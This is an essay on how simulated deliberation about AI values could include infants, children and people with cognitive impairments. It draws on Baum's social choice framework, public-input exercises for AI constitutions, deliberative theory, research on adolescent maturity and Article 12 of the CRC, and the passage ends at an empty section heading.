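# Representing children and people with limited deliberative capacity in simulated deliberation about AI values

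## Simulated deliberation and the people it leaves out

In simulated deliberation, a computer system models people exchanging reasons, and somebody uses the outcome to inform or set a decision. It could be used to decide what values an AI system should hold, such as how far a chatbot should defer to its user or what it should keep private. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing consensus that the developers of language models (the systems behind chatbots) should not settle such matters alone. Simulation is appealing because bringing thousands of people together to debate these questions is slow and expensive.

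Simulated deliberation models people who form a view, communicate it, give reasons for it and revise it when somebody offers better ones. Infants, young children and people with cognitive impairments also live with the resulting AI systems, but many of them cannot deliberate in this way.

### The procedure, step by step

Applied to AI values, simulated deliberation has five steps:

1. The designers choose the participants, meaning the people or kinds of people that the simulation will contain.
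2. They model each participant's views, for example by instructing a language model to speak as that person. A language model under such an instruction is a persona agent.
3. The persona agents exchange reasons. They state positions, answer one another and may change their minds.
4. The system combines the results, by a vote or some other rule.
5. A developer uses the outcome to guide an AI system, for instance by adding a principle to the written rules on which it trains the system.

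In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) carried out the first four steps with a system named ADEPT. The subject was medicine, not AI values: a health system in England has 32 ventilators for 58 eligible adult patients and must adopt one of four allocation rules. Six persona agents, all running on OpenAI's o3 model, gave opening statements, rebutted one another and then voted by secret ballot. Each persona had a file setting out its guiding principle, typical questions, decision criteria and lines of argument to avoid.

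Zohny ran the debate twice, with four of the six personas on both panels: a disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse, a virtue ethicist and a consequentialist (who judges a rule by its total benefit). The other two seats went to a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist in the first debate, and to a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser in the second. Both panels favoured the same policy, a weighted lottery that never withdraws a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. But the second panel spent more of its time on legal risk, public trust and the moral injury to staff, and the four continuing personas changed their final positions. Zohny takes this as evidence that the choice of perspectives can change the outcome. The two debates support a weaker claim, since only the arguments and votes changed and the policy stayed the same. Zohny also held only one debate per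 panel, with a setting that makes the model's answers vary, so some of these changes might have appeared if the same six personas had debated again.

Neither panel included a child or a patient. The disability-rights advocate comes closest, but its role is to represent a legal and moral position against discrimination, based on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD) and Britain's Equality Act 2010. Someone without a disability could hold that position equally well. How accurately persona agents represent the people they portray is a separate question that arises only after someone decides to include those people.

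### Baum's three questions

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, supplies a way to sort the choices that designers make along the way. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, considers any AI system that takes its values from the combined views of society. The designers of such a system must answer three questions:

- **Standing:** whose values count?
- **Measurement:** how does the system identify each person's values?
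- **Aggregation:** how does it combine them into one set of values that can guide behaviour?

Baum argues that designers cannot leave these questions to the AI system or to the participants. A process can reconsider who should be included, but the initial participants make that decision. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. The same argument applies to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI system should act on what people would want if they were as intelligent as the system, because someone must still decide which people to include.

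The other two questions, measurement and aggregation, matter as much. One of Baum's examples for measurement is an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car would speed if it learned from her driving but save energy if it learned from her answers to a questionnaire, and either method could arguably reflect her real values. For aggregation, he cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever wrote to it and picked up obscenities from a small group who wrote a lot. Such a system gives the most influence to the people who communicate most and almost none to those who communicate little or not at all.

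Children are one of Baum's hard cases for standing. Electoral law excludes them on the ground that they lack the capacity for reasoned judgment. Baum replies that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, that leaving out so many people is arguably unfair, and that it could bias an AI system's values wherever the young and the old disagree. But he adds that excluding children may not matter much if parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. This argument, which Baum makes in a few sentences, rests on an assumption about parents' motives, and it is weakest when the question is what a parent may know about a child. He does not discuss people with cognitive impairments.

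Baum later warned, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), that because several rules on standing are ethically defensible, a designer can choose the one that would produce the result they already prefer and then justify it on ethical grounds. An adults-only rule could be used this way, because it looks like an ordinary competence requirement but also excludes children who might object to how adults supervise them.

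### Who took part in the public-input exercises

Several organizations have asked members of the public how AI systems should behave. These exercises involved real people, but they are relevant to simulation because they show whom organizers have treated as the public, and because a designer would naturally use records of them to build persona agents.

In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organization, ran a public input process to gather principles for a "constitution", a written list of rules that a model learns to follow in training. In *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), Anthropic says it sought a roughly representative sample of American adults, so the design excluded minors. Huang and colleagues report that 1,002 people took part, chosen to match the population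 in age, gender, income and geography. Disability was not a sampling criterion, so although some disabled adults very probably took part, nobody can say how many or what they thought.

A screening test further limited the group to people who had both read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. The test was a sensible response to the poor submissions in pilot rounds without it, but it also excluded anyone who does not read the news, a group likely to include many adults with intellectual disabilities.

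Participants voted on short statements and could add their own, 1,127 of them in all, through Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions. The organizers then ranked each statement *s* by its "group-aware consensus", which multiplies together the levels of agreement in each opinion group *g*:

GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*)

If 90% of one group and 50% of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, well short of the roughly 0.723 a statement needed to enter the constitution. The formula is meant to stop a majority from overriding a minority, and it gives a dissenting group of voters considerable power. But the software forms the groups by clustering votes, so people who do not vote belong to no group and cannot lower the score of a rule that harms them.

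*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) draws on a wider range of people. In late 2023, researchers at Oxford and elsewhere had 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, rate the answers of 21 language models in live conversations. The researchers checked that every participant was over 18 and obtained informed consent from each. Their standard demographic questions cover age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency and country, but not disability. Children come up in the survey as recipients of values, since the instructions suggest that participants describing their own values might mention those they would want to teach their children.

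OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each prompt in a series. Participants had to be able to read English, which excluded infants and anyone who uses no language. The company describes a wide spread of ages, genders, races, education levels and experience with AI, but this description does not show whether any participant was under 18 or had a cognitive impairment. OpenAI also acknowledges that participants judged each behaviour in isolation. For example, they gave opinions on erotica without weighing children's safety.

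In January 2026 OpenAI published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a further dataset from the same work. Hitzig and colleagues took the criteria for good and bad answers that the original participants had written and rated, and tested them on 982 people, of whom 685 were returning participants and 297 were new recruits from 31 countries. The dataset has a full version, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a shorter one, which keeps at most four highly rated and mutually compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues say that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the pool's dominant perspectives. It can therefore leave out a criterion that matters intensely to a few people, even if they wrote it themselves.

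Recruitment partly explains who is missing. In an update on an earlier grant programme for public input, OpenAI reported that most of the teams it funded had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor access to digital technology, and that some found online recruits more optimistic about AI than others. With suitable consent procedures, better outreach could bring in more adults with mild impairments and more older children, but it would not help include infants.

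### Three arrangements

A designer who wants to give such people some place in a simulated deliberation has three arrangements to choose from.

A **simulated participant** is a persona agent or other model that speaks in the deliberation as the child or the impaired person. In Baum's terms, the person has standing, and the model measures the person's views.

With a **guardian's proxy**, a parent, legal guardian or carer, real or simulated, speaks or votes on the person's behalf. The person has standing, but someone else reports what they value or need. Baum discusses measurement by proxy mainly for future generations and nature, and notes that it raises the further questions of who should hold the proxy and how to measure what the proxy holder reports.

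In one arrangement, a child or a person with limited deliberative capacity has no seat, and the other participants must take that person's interests into account. Baum's remark about parents applies here, since parents who have standing only for themselves bring their own views, which may or may not include concern for the child.

The three differ partly in what they are meant to convey. A person's view is what they think or want, while their interests are what would be good for them, whatever they think. A toddler with an ear infection wants the doctor to stop but has an interest in the doctor carrying on. Baum similarly separates what people value from what is good for them, and concludes that an AI system designed to serve people's interests does not, strictly, take its values from society. When others weigh a child's interests in a deliberation, the result reflects their opinion of what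 is good for the child. A simulated participant is supposed to convey the child's own view, which presupposes that the child has one. A guardian can try to convey either the child's view or the child's interests, and needs to know which is wanted.

One principle in Anthropic's public constitution seems to be an example of the third arrangement. Under this principle, the model should prefer the response that is most understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities. The organizers assembled it from three statements that participants had submitted. The model trained on the constitution showed less social bias than a comparison model on a standard test, and Huang and colleagues single out disability status as one of the areas of improvement. This is encouraging, but disabled participants may have written the statements themselves, and a lower bias score is little evidence that a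 model handles a disabled user's secrets well.

### A value question and four people

The arrangements are easier to compare on a specific question, such as when an AI system may tell carers what it has learned about the person who relies on it. Carers are often the people best placed to help, but they may also be the people from whom that person most wants privacy. The question is especially awkward for the guardian's proxy, because the guardian who votes on the rule may be the person who would receive the information.

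Existing public input does not settle whether an AI should report what a child tells it about being hurt. Anthropic's public constitution includes one principle favoring the response that "least invades privacy" and another favoring the response least likely to let a human being come to harm through inaction. In such a case, these principles conflict, and the organizers gave neither more weight. They had also removed from the vote a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, on the ground that the model could not report anything. That was reasonable for the chatbot they had in mind, but the designers of a device that can alert a parent or a nurse need a rule for reporting.

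Four invented cases show how differently the question falls on different people.

A six-month-old infant sleeps beside an AI monitor that tracks breathing, movement and crying. The infant has never had a view about what the monitor should disclose, but has a strong interest in a parent learning of a fever at once. The monitor also records how long the crying goes unanswered. The parents are the obvious people to tell about this, but someone else may need the information more.

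A nine-year-old confides in a chatbot about bullying at school and asks it to tell nobody. The child can state a view and support it by explaining that the bullying got worse the last time a parent complained to the school. It may still be in the child's interest for an adult to find out, and how strongly so depends on what the child has told the chatbot.

A man with profound cognitive impairment uses no language and, as far as anyone can tell, forms no views on public questions. An AI aid interprets his sounds, movements and facial expressions for the staff who look after him. The aid exists to inform carers, so the difficulty is setting limits on what it shares and with whom. If it detects that he tenses whenever a particular care worker enters the room, somebody must decide whom to tell, and he cannot correct the aid if it has misread him.

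A woman with dementia talks every day to an AI companion, which detects that she has started getting lost on her way home and that a stranger has been calling her about money. Her family knows that she guarded her privacy for decades. Some days she asks the companion not to tell anyone, but on others she is frightened and wants her daughter told. Unlike the infant and the man with the communication aid, she has left a long record of her views, and part of the problem is whether that record or her present wishes should take priority.

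## What deliberative capacity is

Deliberative capacity is the set of abilities that simulated deliberation assumes, from forming a view to revising it in response to reasons. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. The woman with dementia forms and communicates views, but when her wishes change from one day to the next, it is hard to know whether she has changed her mind for a reason.

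### The parts, and who has them

The nine-year-old's conversation with the chatbot contains most of the parts of deliberative capacity. The child has a view about who should know of the bullying, communicates it and gives a reason for it. Answering other people's reasons is a further ability. If the chatbot replied that a school counsellor could step in without revealing who had complained, the child might answer that the bullies would guess. Revising means changing a view because of what somebody has said. For example, the child might come to agree that a counsellor may be told but not a parent.

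Forming a view and communicating it are also separate abilities, so somebody who says nothing may still have a view. *A hard case for the ethics of supported voting* concerns voters who have reached a judgment about an election but cannot communicate it or act on it because of a disability. An infant, by contrast, communicates a great deal by crying, but hunger and pain are not views about what a monitor should disclose.

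On the question of what an AI system may tell carers, the four people compare roughly like this:

| Person | Forms a view | Communicates it | Gives reasons | Answers reasons | Revises the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month-old infant | No | No; crying signals needs | No | No | No |
| Nine-year-old | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, if somebody explains the options | Probably |
| Man with profound cognitive impairment | None that anyone can detect | No; his reactions suggest likes and dislikes | No | No | No |
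| Woman with dementia | Yes | Yes | On some days | On some days, with reminders | Uncertain |

The man's row is less secure than the infant's because it depends on what other people have managed to detect. The woman's last entry is uncertain because she might change her position after hearing an argument or because she has forgotten yesterday's conversation. Only the first counts as revising her view, and the two would look the same in a transcript unless somebody asked her why she changed it.

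### Capacity, moral status and legal standing

Deliberative capacity does not settle whether a person matters morally. The infant has none of the five abilities, yet hardly anyone would say that the infant's pain counts for less. Someone has moral status if others can wrong them or must take their good into account for its own sake. When discussing theories that base morality on discussion, the advocacy organization Animal Ethics similarly distinguishes being able to join a moral discussion from being vulnerable to moral harm. Those who take part must therefore consider the needs of those who cannot.

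Legal standing is different again, because it depends on whether the law treats a person's decisions as valid. *Not Just Guardianship*, a law review article, points out that a person can lose it without any court hearing, because a notary, banker or doctor may judge them unable to make a particular decision. The article argues that such tests of mental capacity violate the CRPD. People can also lack legal standing when they are plainly able to state a view. Heyer's *Eating in Public* opens with a man's demand to the authorities: "I, David Rector, want my voting rights restored, immediately."

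A designer cannot infer from someone's inability to deliberate whether that person's interests should count. A legal bar on voting is also poor evidence that a person cannot hold or explain a view.

### The case for a threshold

On a threshold account, people may take part in a deliberation once they have a minimum level of the required abilities. The best-known version comes from Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher who held that moral rules get their validity from agreement reached through discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* sets out the rules he borrowed from the legal theorist Robert Alexy for such a discussion. Everyone with the "competence to speak and act" may take part. Participants may question or introduce any assertion and express their attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may use coercion to stop a speaker from exercising these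 rights.

The opening rule guarantees entry to competent speakers but neither admits nor excludes anyone else. Habermas's definition of discourse excludes other people, because taking part means offering reasons to convince everyone else to accept a disputed claim. The result is supposed to depend only on the "unforced force of the better argument", so participants must be able to recognize a better argument and accept it.

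The case for a threshold is that deliberation, unlike a poll, is meant to produce an outcome that depends on reasons. That is possible only if the participants offer reasons and respond to them. On this view, a person who can do neither cannot deliberate, and including that person makes part of the procedure a poll.

The opening premise is sound, since without it a survey would do instead of a simulated discussion. The middle premise is true of the group but not of every contribution. Habermas himself lets participants express needs, and others can reason about a need even when the person who has it gives no argument. If the man's tensing leads others to ask what a care worker has been doing, it has contributed to an exchange of reasons. The conclusion therefore holds only in a narrower form. Such a person cannot fill the role of someone who argues and answers, though they may have some other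 place in the procedure.

Even this narrow conclusion does not justify excluding everyone under 18. "Competence to speak and act" is a low standard, and the nine-year-old meets it. In a simulation, the standard makes sense only when applied to the person being represented, but a designer can easily apply it to the persona agent instead. Everyone would then pass, because an agent can produce fluent reasons even on behalf of an infant.

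Habermas's theory has a further difficulty with people who cannot speak. Habermas (1998) writes that a norm can claim validity only if it could win the agreement of all those concerned "in their capacity as participants in a practical discourse". An infant is among those concerned but is not a participant. Afsahi (2020), in *Disabled Lives in Deliberative Systems*, describes this as a conflict between the democratic principle that everyone affected should be included and the discursive principle that participants should be able to exchange reasons. She adds that theorists of deliberative democracy have mostly not addressed it.

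Habermas offers a partial answer, since participants may imagine themselves in the position of absent people, including the unborn. Aparicio Payá (2018), in *Ética discursiva y diversidad funcional*, accordingly defends this family of theories as an adequate basis for duties of justice to all disabled people. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more people the participants have to imagine, the less their discussion differs from one person thinking alone. This objection is a difficulty for simulated deliberation, where a model simulates every participant.

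### Two criticisms of the threshold

The political theorist Stacy Clifford Simplican (2015) objects to having a capacity threshold at all. In *The Capacity Contract*, she argues that the exclusion of disabled people has shaped democratic politics. The contract is an unwritten bargain that gives people political standing only if they have enough cognitive capacity. Catholic Medical Quarterly's *Book Review* summarizes her charge that democracy as now practised deprives people with intellectual disabilities of standing because it expects citizens to reason, reflect and deliberate. The review names John Locke, a founding figure of liberal thought, as an early source of the idea that standing depends on capacity.

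In her dissertation, *Indispensable Idiocy* (2011, written as Stacy Clifford), Simplican argues that democratic theorists base human equality on personhood, then give personhood cognitive requirements that some human beings do not meet. She adds that theorists who divide human beings this way also exaggerate what ordinary citizens can do.

The public-input exercises support her claim about ordinary citizens in one respect. Anthropic's participants did not have to give a reason for any vote, answer an objection or reconsider. The nine-year-old can give a reason but was too young for the sample. If the exclusion were based on capacity, organizers would have had to test the adults for it too.

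Her claim about equality is right as a criticism of theories that derive moral status from reasoning ability. It has less force against a designer who separates moral status from reasoning ability and requires only that the person in a particular seat be able to argue. That designer still has to explain how people without such a seat will affect the result, and Simplican's history gives reason to doubt any promise that others will look after them.

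Iris Marion Young, another political theorist, argues that argument matters but is not enough. *Elements of communicative democracy*, from Internet: Knowledge and Community, quotes her proposal to add "greeting, rhetoric, and storytelling". Greeting means acknowledging the others present as people to whom one owes an answer. Rhetoric covers emotional and figurative speech and the ways a speaker addresses a particular audience. Storytelling lets people convey a situation their listeners have never been in. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young also questions the idea that citizens must set aside their particular concerns to deliberate about the common good.

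This helps the nine-year-old and the woman with dementia considerably. A child who describes what happened the day after the parent complained has told the group something important about disclosure, even without stating a principle. A story seems to change minds only when listeners take a reason from it, which would make storytelling another form of argument. That still supports Young's practical point, because a procedure that admits only explicit arguments will miss some reasons.

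Her proposal does much less for the infant and the man. Rhetoric and storytelling both use language, and a person can recognize the infant by greeting it without learning anything about what it needs. Rollo makes this objection to deliberative theory in general, arguing that theorists who give speech priority everywhere exclude political actors who do not speak, including some disabled citizens. *Disabling Democracy* (2009) proposes that people without speech can take part through their bodies, which would make deliberation bodily as well as verbal. This proposal has some merit, because a legislator who meets the man may ask questions that no briefing paper would have prompted, but the meeting would not mean that he had taken a position on disclosure. In a text-based simulation he has no physical presence, so he can take part in this way only if somebody who knows him supplies a description.

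A graded account gives each person a role that uses the abilities they have, rather than setting a single cut-off, so nobody needs every ability. In Afsahi's version, deliberation is a system in which different settings make up for one another's shortcomings. She describes three ways such a system can include cognitively disabled people: theorists can recognize contributions that are not arguments, groups of people in similar situations can meet among themselves, and representatives can bring a group's perspective into wider discussion.

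Under a graded account, it is hard to decide how much a partial contribution should count. If influence rose with reasoning ability, consistency would require giving some adults more votes than others. Giving everyone equal influence would let whoever interpreted the man's reactions control a full share. A designer can partly avoid the problem by fitting each person's role to their capacity but giving everyone the same vote. The child, for example, could tell a story and answer simple questions.

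### Capacity with support

Whether someone reaches a threshold, or how far along a scale they come, depends on the help available when somebody assesses them. Khorasanee and Carter (2021), in *Supported Voting*, develop this for elections. They start from three cases that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum distinguished by how an impairment affects voting, and add a fourth:

- Case A: the person could vote, but stigma or a lack of adjustments prevents it. Examples are people with limited reading or severe anxiety.
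- Case B: the person has coherent views, but only a few trusted people can understand how they express them.
- Case C: the person cannot form or communicate coherent political views alone.
- Case D: the person cannot respond to prompts at all, even with an aide.

The cases differ in what is missing. In Case A only access is missing, and in Case B the gap is in communication. In Case C the person needs help forming the view itself. Khorasanee and Carter doubt that Case D is common but concede that such people probably exist and that a guardian may be appropriate for them.

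For people in Case C, they propose an aide who works in one of three ways. An "expert" aide explains the options and connects them with preferences the person already has, such as a love of music or compassion for animals. This suits people whose preferences do not form a political view. A "Socratic" aide asks questions without introducing new material, which may help someone who has clear preferences but cannot weigh them against one another, as can happen with Down's syndrome. A "deliberative" aide offers information and arguments for the person to answer. Their example is someone with Alzheimer's disease who has strong values but cannot remember the candidates' policies between conversations.

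The woman with dementia fits that last description closely. If someone asks her out of the blue whether an AI companion should report to families, she may have little to say. But if an aide reminds her each time what the companion records and who would receive it, she may express the same concern for privacy that her family remembers. Without the reminders, an assessor would mistake a measure of her memory for a measure of her judgment. The man responds to something, since he reacts when a certain care worker enters, but only patient attempts at support could show whether he belongs in Case C or Case D.

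The philosophers David Wasserman and Jeff McMahan had already objected to this kind of collaboration. They argue that when an impairment is severe, the collaborator contributes so much that the result is the collaborator's own, just as a suit is the tailor's work however well it fits the wearer. Khorasanee and Carter reply that a customer still chooses the fabric and the buttons. They also argue that voting rights express respect for citizens whose voices deserve a hearing, and do not reward people for reasoning unaided. Their reply works for someone who chooses when an aide presents options, but it is weaker for someone whose love of music is the main evidence for a vote on taxation, because the aide has to supply nearly all of the connection between the two.

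Khorasanee and Carter want safeguards for this reason. The aide should not be the person's carer, both because carers must act on their own judgment of what is best and because people may hide their opinions from someone they depend on. Aides should record how they reached their interpretation, in notes or on video. In the most demanding version, several aides work with the person separately and then vote on what the person would choose. Comparing the aides' conclusions before the vote would also be a rough test of capacity, because if they keep reaching different answers, those answers probably come from the aides rather than the person.

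This model concerns elections in which a real person meets a real aide. A designer could use its methods to collect views for a simulation, but a persona agent that has never met the person cannot give the support that an aide gives.

### When reasoning matures

Some of the abilities involved have been studied directly in older children. *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) reports results for 5,227 of the 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 recruited in cities in China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. Each participant spent two hours on computerized tests and questionnaires.

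One group of tests measured cognitive capacity, which supports reasoning in calm conditions. Participants repeated strings of digits in reverse, completed a working-memory task and produced as many words as they could in a minute. Another group of tests measured psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations. These tests included a questionnaire on resisting peer pressure, choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, a gambling game with good and bad decks of cards, and a planning puzzle in which researchers timed how long participants waited before their first move.

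Cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after about 16, while psychosocial maturity was still rising after 18. Icenogle and colleagues call this difference a "maturity gap" and recommend two legal age limits. The first, perhaps 16, would apply to decisions free of time pressure, strong emotion and coercion. The second, 18 or above, would apply to decisions in which immaturity could distort judgment.

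The pattern for cognitive capacity was fairly consistent across countries, with Jordan the clear exception. Psychosocial maturity varied much more. It showed no age trend in Jordan or Kenya, levelled off in the 20s in the United States, and declined after the mid-20s in Colombia. The study is limited because the researchers compared people of different ages at one time instead of following the same people as they grew up. The results for emotionally charged decisions also come from games and self-reports that participants completed individually, with no friends watching and little at stake.

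The study was a replication. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* reports that earlier research on more than 900 people aged 10 to 30 had found the same gap, in which logical reasoning and memory were mature by 16 but self-control did not mature until the 20s.

Later work qualifies these findings but does not overturn them. Dashiell, in *This Is When Your Kid's Brain Comes Online*, reports on a large study which found that executive function, a set of skills that includes working memory and self-control, typically matures at around 18. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage*, a review article, places the peak of cognitive ability in people's thirties or later. The age when people reach "adult level" therefore depends on the skill tested and the adults chosen for comparison.

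Children of the same age also differ a good deal in cognitive and physical maturity, so age is at best a rough guide to either. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* followed 141 young people between the ages of 11 and 18 and estimated their ages from tests of self-control, risky choices and emotional processing. The estimates came within about ten months of their actual ages, but with a correlation of 0.71, they accounted for only about half of the variation in age. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* compared adolescents of the same age whose skeletons had matured at different rates, and found better working memory and faster processing in those with more mature skeletons.

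### What this means for a limit at 18

The evidence gives little support to a fixed age limit of 18 for a deliberation about AI values. Participants can usually take their time, and they are choosing a general rule, which is closer to the calm decisions for which Icenogle and colleagues suggest 16. Choosing a rule is different from making a decision in a situation it governs. A 16-year-old who has just sent an embarrassing message to a chatbot may be in no state to decide who should see it, but can consider on another day what chatbots in general should pass on to parents.

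The need for consent is a separate reason for the limit, unrelated to reasoning ability, and researchers can often meet it. Icenogle and colleagues tested children as young as 10 by obtaining parental consent and the child's own agreement, and in Sweden participants over 15 did not need a parent's consent. Requiring parental consent works less well when the subject is what children may keep from their parents, because a parent who dislikes the question can keep the child out of the study.

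The study leaves much more open about younger children. Its youngest participants were a year older than the child in the bullying case. It also compared children with adults and set no minimum score for taking part in deliberation, so a low score at age 10 shows that a child has further to develop, not whether the child can contribute now. None of the tests required participants to defend an opinion about privacy or reconsider it after hearing an objection. To find out whether nine-year-olds can do this, a researcher would have to put the question to them, with explanations they could follow. The CRC takes a similar approach, since it presumes that a child can form views and does not require the child to prove it.

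## The child's right to be heard

Article 12 of the CRC covers every child who is "capable of forming his or her own views". States must guarantee that these children can speak freely about any matter that affects them, and must give their views due weight in accordance with their age and maturity. The article also requires that children have an opportunity to speak in court cases and administrative proceedings, either directly or through a representative. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, interprets the article phrase by phrase in *The right of the child to be heard* (2009), also known as General Comment No. 12. General comments guide states in applying a treaty but do not bind them as the treaty does.

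### Who can form a view

The Committee reads the words "capable of forming his or her own views" as a duty on states to assess, as far as possible, whether a child can form a view, rather than as a test the child must pass before being heard. States must start by presuming that the child can. The article sets no minimum age, and the Committee discourages states from adding one in law or in practice.

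The Committee welcomes a fixed age for consent to medical treatment, since a child above that age can consent without an individual assessment of capacity. But it strongly recommends giving due weight to the view of any younger child who can express an informed one. An age limit can therefore determine who makes a decision without excluding younger children from being heard. The public-input exercises that recruited only adults applied the limit of 18 to both deciding and being heard, so younger people could not express a view in them.

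A child only needs to know enough about a matter to form a view on it. The nine-year-old who confided in a chatbot about bullying only needs to understand that the chatbot might pass the conversation to a parent or teacher, and what could happen then. The child does not need to understand how a language model works.

Article 12 is harder to apply to the infant. The Committee says research shows that children can form views from the youngest age, even when they cannot put them into words. States must therefore recognize play, body language, facial expressions, drawing and painting as ways of expressing a view. A baby who frets whenever a parent attaches a sensor is expressing a preference about the sensor, but not a view about who should receive the monitor's records. Article 12 thus gives the infant some influence over the design of the monitor but hardly any over the disclosure rule.

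### A view of the child's own

Expressing a view "freely" means doing so without pressure or manipulation. The Committee describes speaking as a choice, so the child may also stay silent. The view must be the child's own "and not the views of others". The child needs information to form a view, so parents and the people conducting the hearing have to explain the matter, the options and the consequences.

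It is hard to explain a choice to a child without influencing the answer. A developer that wants nine-year-olds' opinions on a disclosure rule has to tell them why an adult might need to know what a child has typed. Most of them will probably favour disclosure if the developer mentions only children whom a teacher helped, and oppose it if the developer mentions only children whose bullies found out, so a fair explanation would include both kinds of example.

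The Committee also warns that a hearing can be traumatic for the child and that adults should not interview a child more often than necessary, especially about harmful events. Any large consultation on whether an AI system should report abuse would include some children who have experienced it, whether or not the organizers know who they are.

### Matters affecting the child

The working group that drafted the CRC rejected a proposal to list the matters on which children should have a say and chose the open phrase "all matters affecting the child". According to the Committee, the word "affecting" was meant to make clear that "no general political mandate was intended". But the Committee also wants the phrase read broadly, and asks states to listen to children wherever their perspective could improve a solution.

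The remark about a political mandate could justify excluding children from deliberation about some AI values, but not all. The argument for excluding them is that the values of a system that talks to everyone are a matter of general politics, in which Article 12 gives children no say. This holds for how a chatbot should discuss tax policy, which affects children only remotely. But whether a chatbot may report what a child tells it affects children at least as directly as school discipline, one of the Committee's own examples. A designer would therefore have to consider each question separately, and children should help decide which ones concern them. Sean Molloy, a legal scholar, makes a similar criticism of the Committee and its practice. *The Committee on the Rights of the Child and Article 12* (Molloy, 2024) notes that the Committee's recommendations never direct states to ask children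 which issues matter to them.

### How much weight

Listening to a child's view and then ignoring it does not satisfy the article. The Committee says that age alone cannot determine how much a view counts, because children's understanding also depends on information, experience, environment, social expectations and support. Decision makers have to assess maturity case by case. The Committee defines maturity as the ability to understand a matter and its implications, and to express views on it in a "reasonable and independent manner". The assessment matters more when the decision has a larger effect on the child's life. If the child can form a view reasonably and independently, the decision maker must treat it as a significant factor.

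These instructions suit a judge hearing one child better than a developer consulting thousands. The Committee still wants states to hear groups of children, though it accepts that maturity is harder to assess when children speak as a group. It says the task is easier with a lasting group, such as a school class.

The instructions also do not include a rule for combining views. Molloy quotes questions that another scholar, Krappmann, has raised about the article, including whether it confers a right to decide or a right to influence a decision. The phrase "due weight" points to influence but does not specify how much. A designer therefore cannot use Article 12 to work out what share of the result nine-year-olds should have, or whether they should have a vote.

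### Speaking through someone else

In court cases and administrative proceedings, a child may speak directly or through a representative or "an appropriate body". The Committee recommends hearing the child directly wherever possible. The representative may be a parent, a lawyer or someone else, such as a social worker. The Committee warns that the child's interests may conflict with those of the most obvious representative, the parent.

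It requires representatives to transmit the child's views correctly and to represent exclusively the child's interests. These requirements can conflict. A lawyer for the nine-year-old may believe that a teacher should know about the bullying, but the first requirement still obliges the lawyer to report that the child wants nobody told.

The Committee says that states must give children of any age access to confidential medical advice without parental consent where their safety or well-being requires it, for example where there is violence at home. It also wants children's institutions to have people to whom a child can report mistreatment "in confidence and safety". Neither passage is about AI, but together they suggest that a rule under which a chatbot always tells parents what a child confides would fit badly with the CRC, at least where a parent may be the source of the danger.

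Parents may also know too little about their children's use of AI to represent them well. Digital Watch's *WS #376 Elevating Childrens Voices in AI Design* covers a 2025 Internet Governance Forum workshop where Maria Eira of UNICRI, a UN crime and justice research institute, presented a global survey. Many parents did not know how their children used AI for personal purposes, and parents who regularly used AI themselves tended to view its effects on children more positively. If this also holds for parents in a deliberation, their views on what children need from a chatbot may partly reflect their own experience with chatbots.

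### The five steps and best interests

The Committee divides a hearing into five steps:

1. **Preparation.** The adults responsible tell the child about the right to speak, the form the hearing will take and the effect that the child's views could have.
2. **The hearing.** Somebody who is willing to listen talks with the child, preferably in confidence and in a conversation, not an examination.
3. **Assessment of capacity.** The decision maker considers whether this child can form a view in a reasonable and independent manner.
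4. **Feedback.** The decision maker tells the child the outcome and explains how the child's views affected it.
5. **Complaints and remedies.** The child can complain or appeal if somebody has disregarded the right.

The Committee regards feedback as a guarantee that the hearing was not a formality, and points out that a child who receives an explanation may accept it, insist or propose something else. A comment in Slaw's *Meaningful Participation of Children and Youth in Justice* (2026), a Canadian legal article, describes judges who write their decisions as letters to the child, setting out the child's views and how the judge took them into account. A developer could also explain its decisions to the children it consults about disclosure. For example, it could tell them that it had kept bullying confidential, as they asked, but had made an exception for threats to life. Children who thought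 the exception too broad could then object to it.

Hearing the child is also part of working out what is good for the child. Under Article 3 of the CRC, the child's best interests must be a primary consideration in all actions concerning children, including legislation. The Committee sees "no tension" between Articles 3 and 12, because Article 3 sets the goal and Article 12 gives the method for reaching it. Nobody can apply Article 3 correctly without hearing the child, and this also holds for the interests of children as a group.

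This is convincing as an account of procedure. An adult who has not asked the nine-year-old what happened after the last complaint to the school cannot judge whether another would help. But the conflict remains if, after everybody has listened, an adult still thinks that the child's wish would lead to harm. The adult may then act against the wish but owes the child an explanation. A simulated deliberation in which other participants weigh children's interests also needs a hearing for those children who can form views.

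### Lundy's four elements

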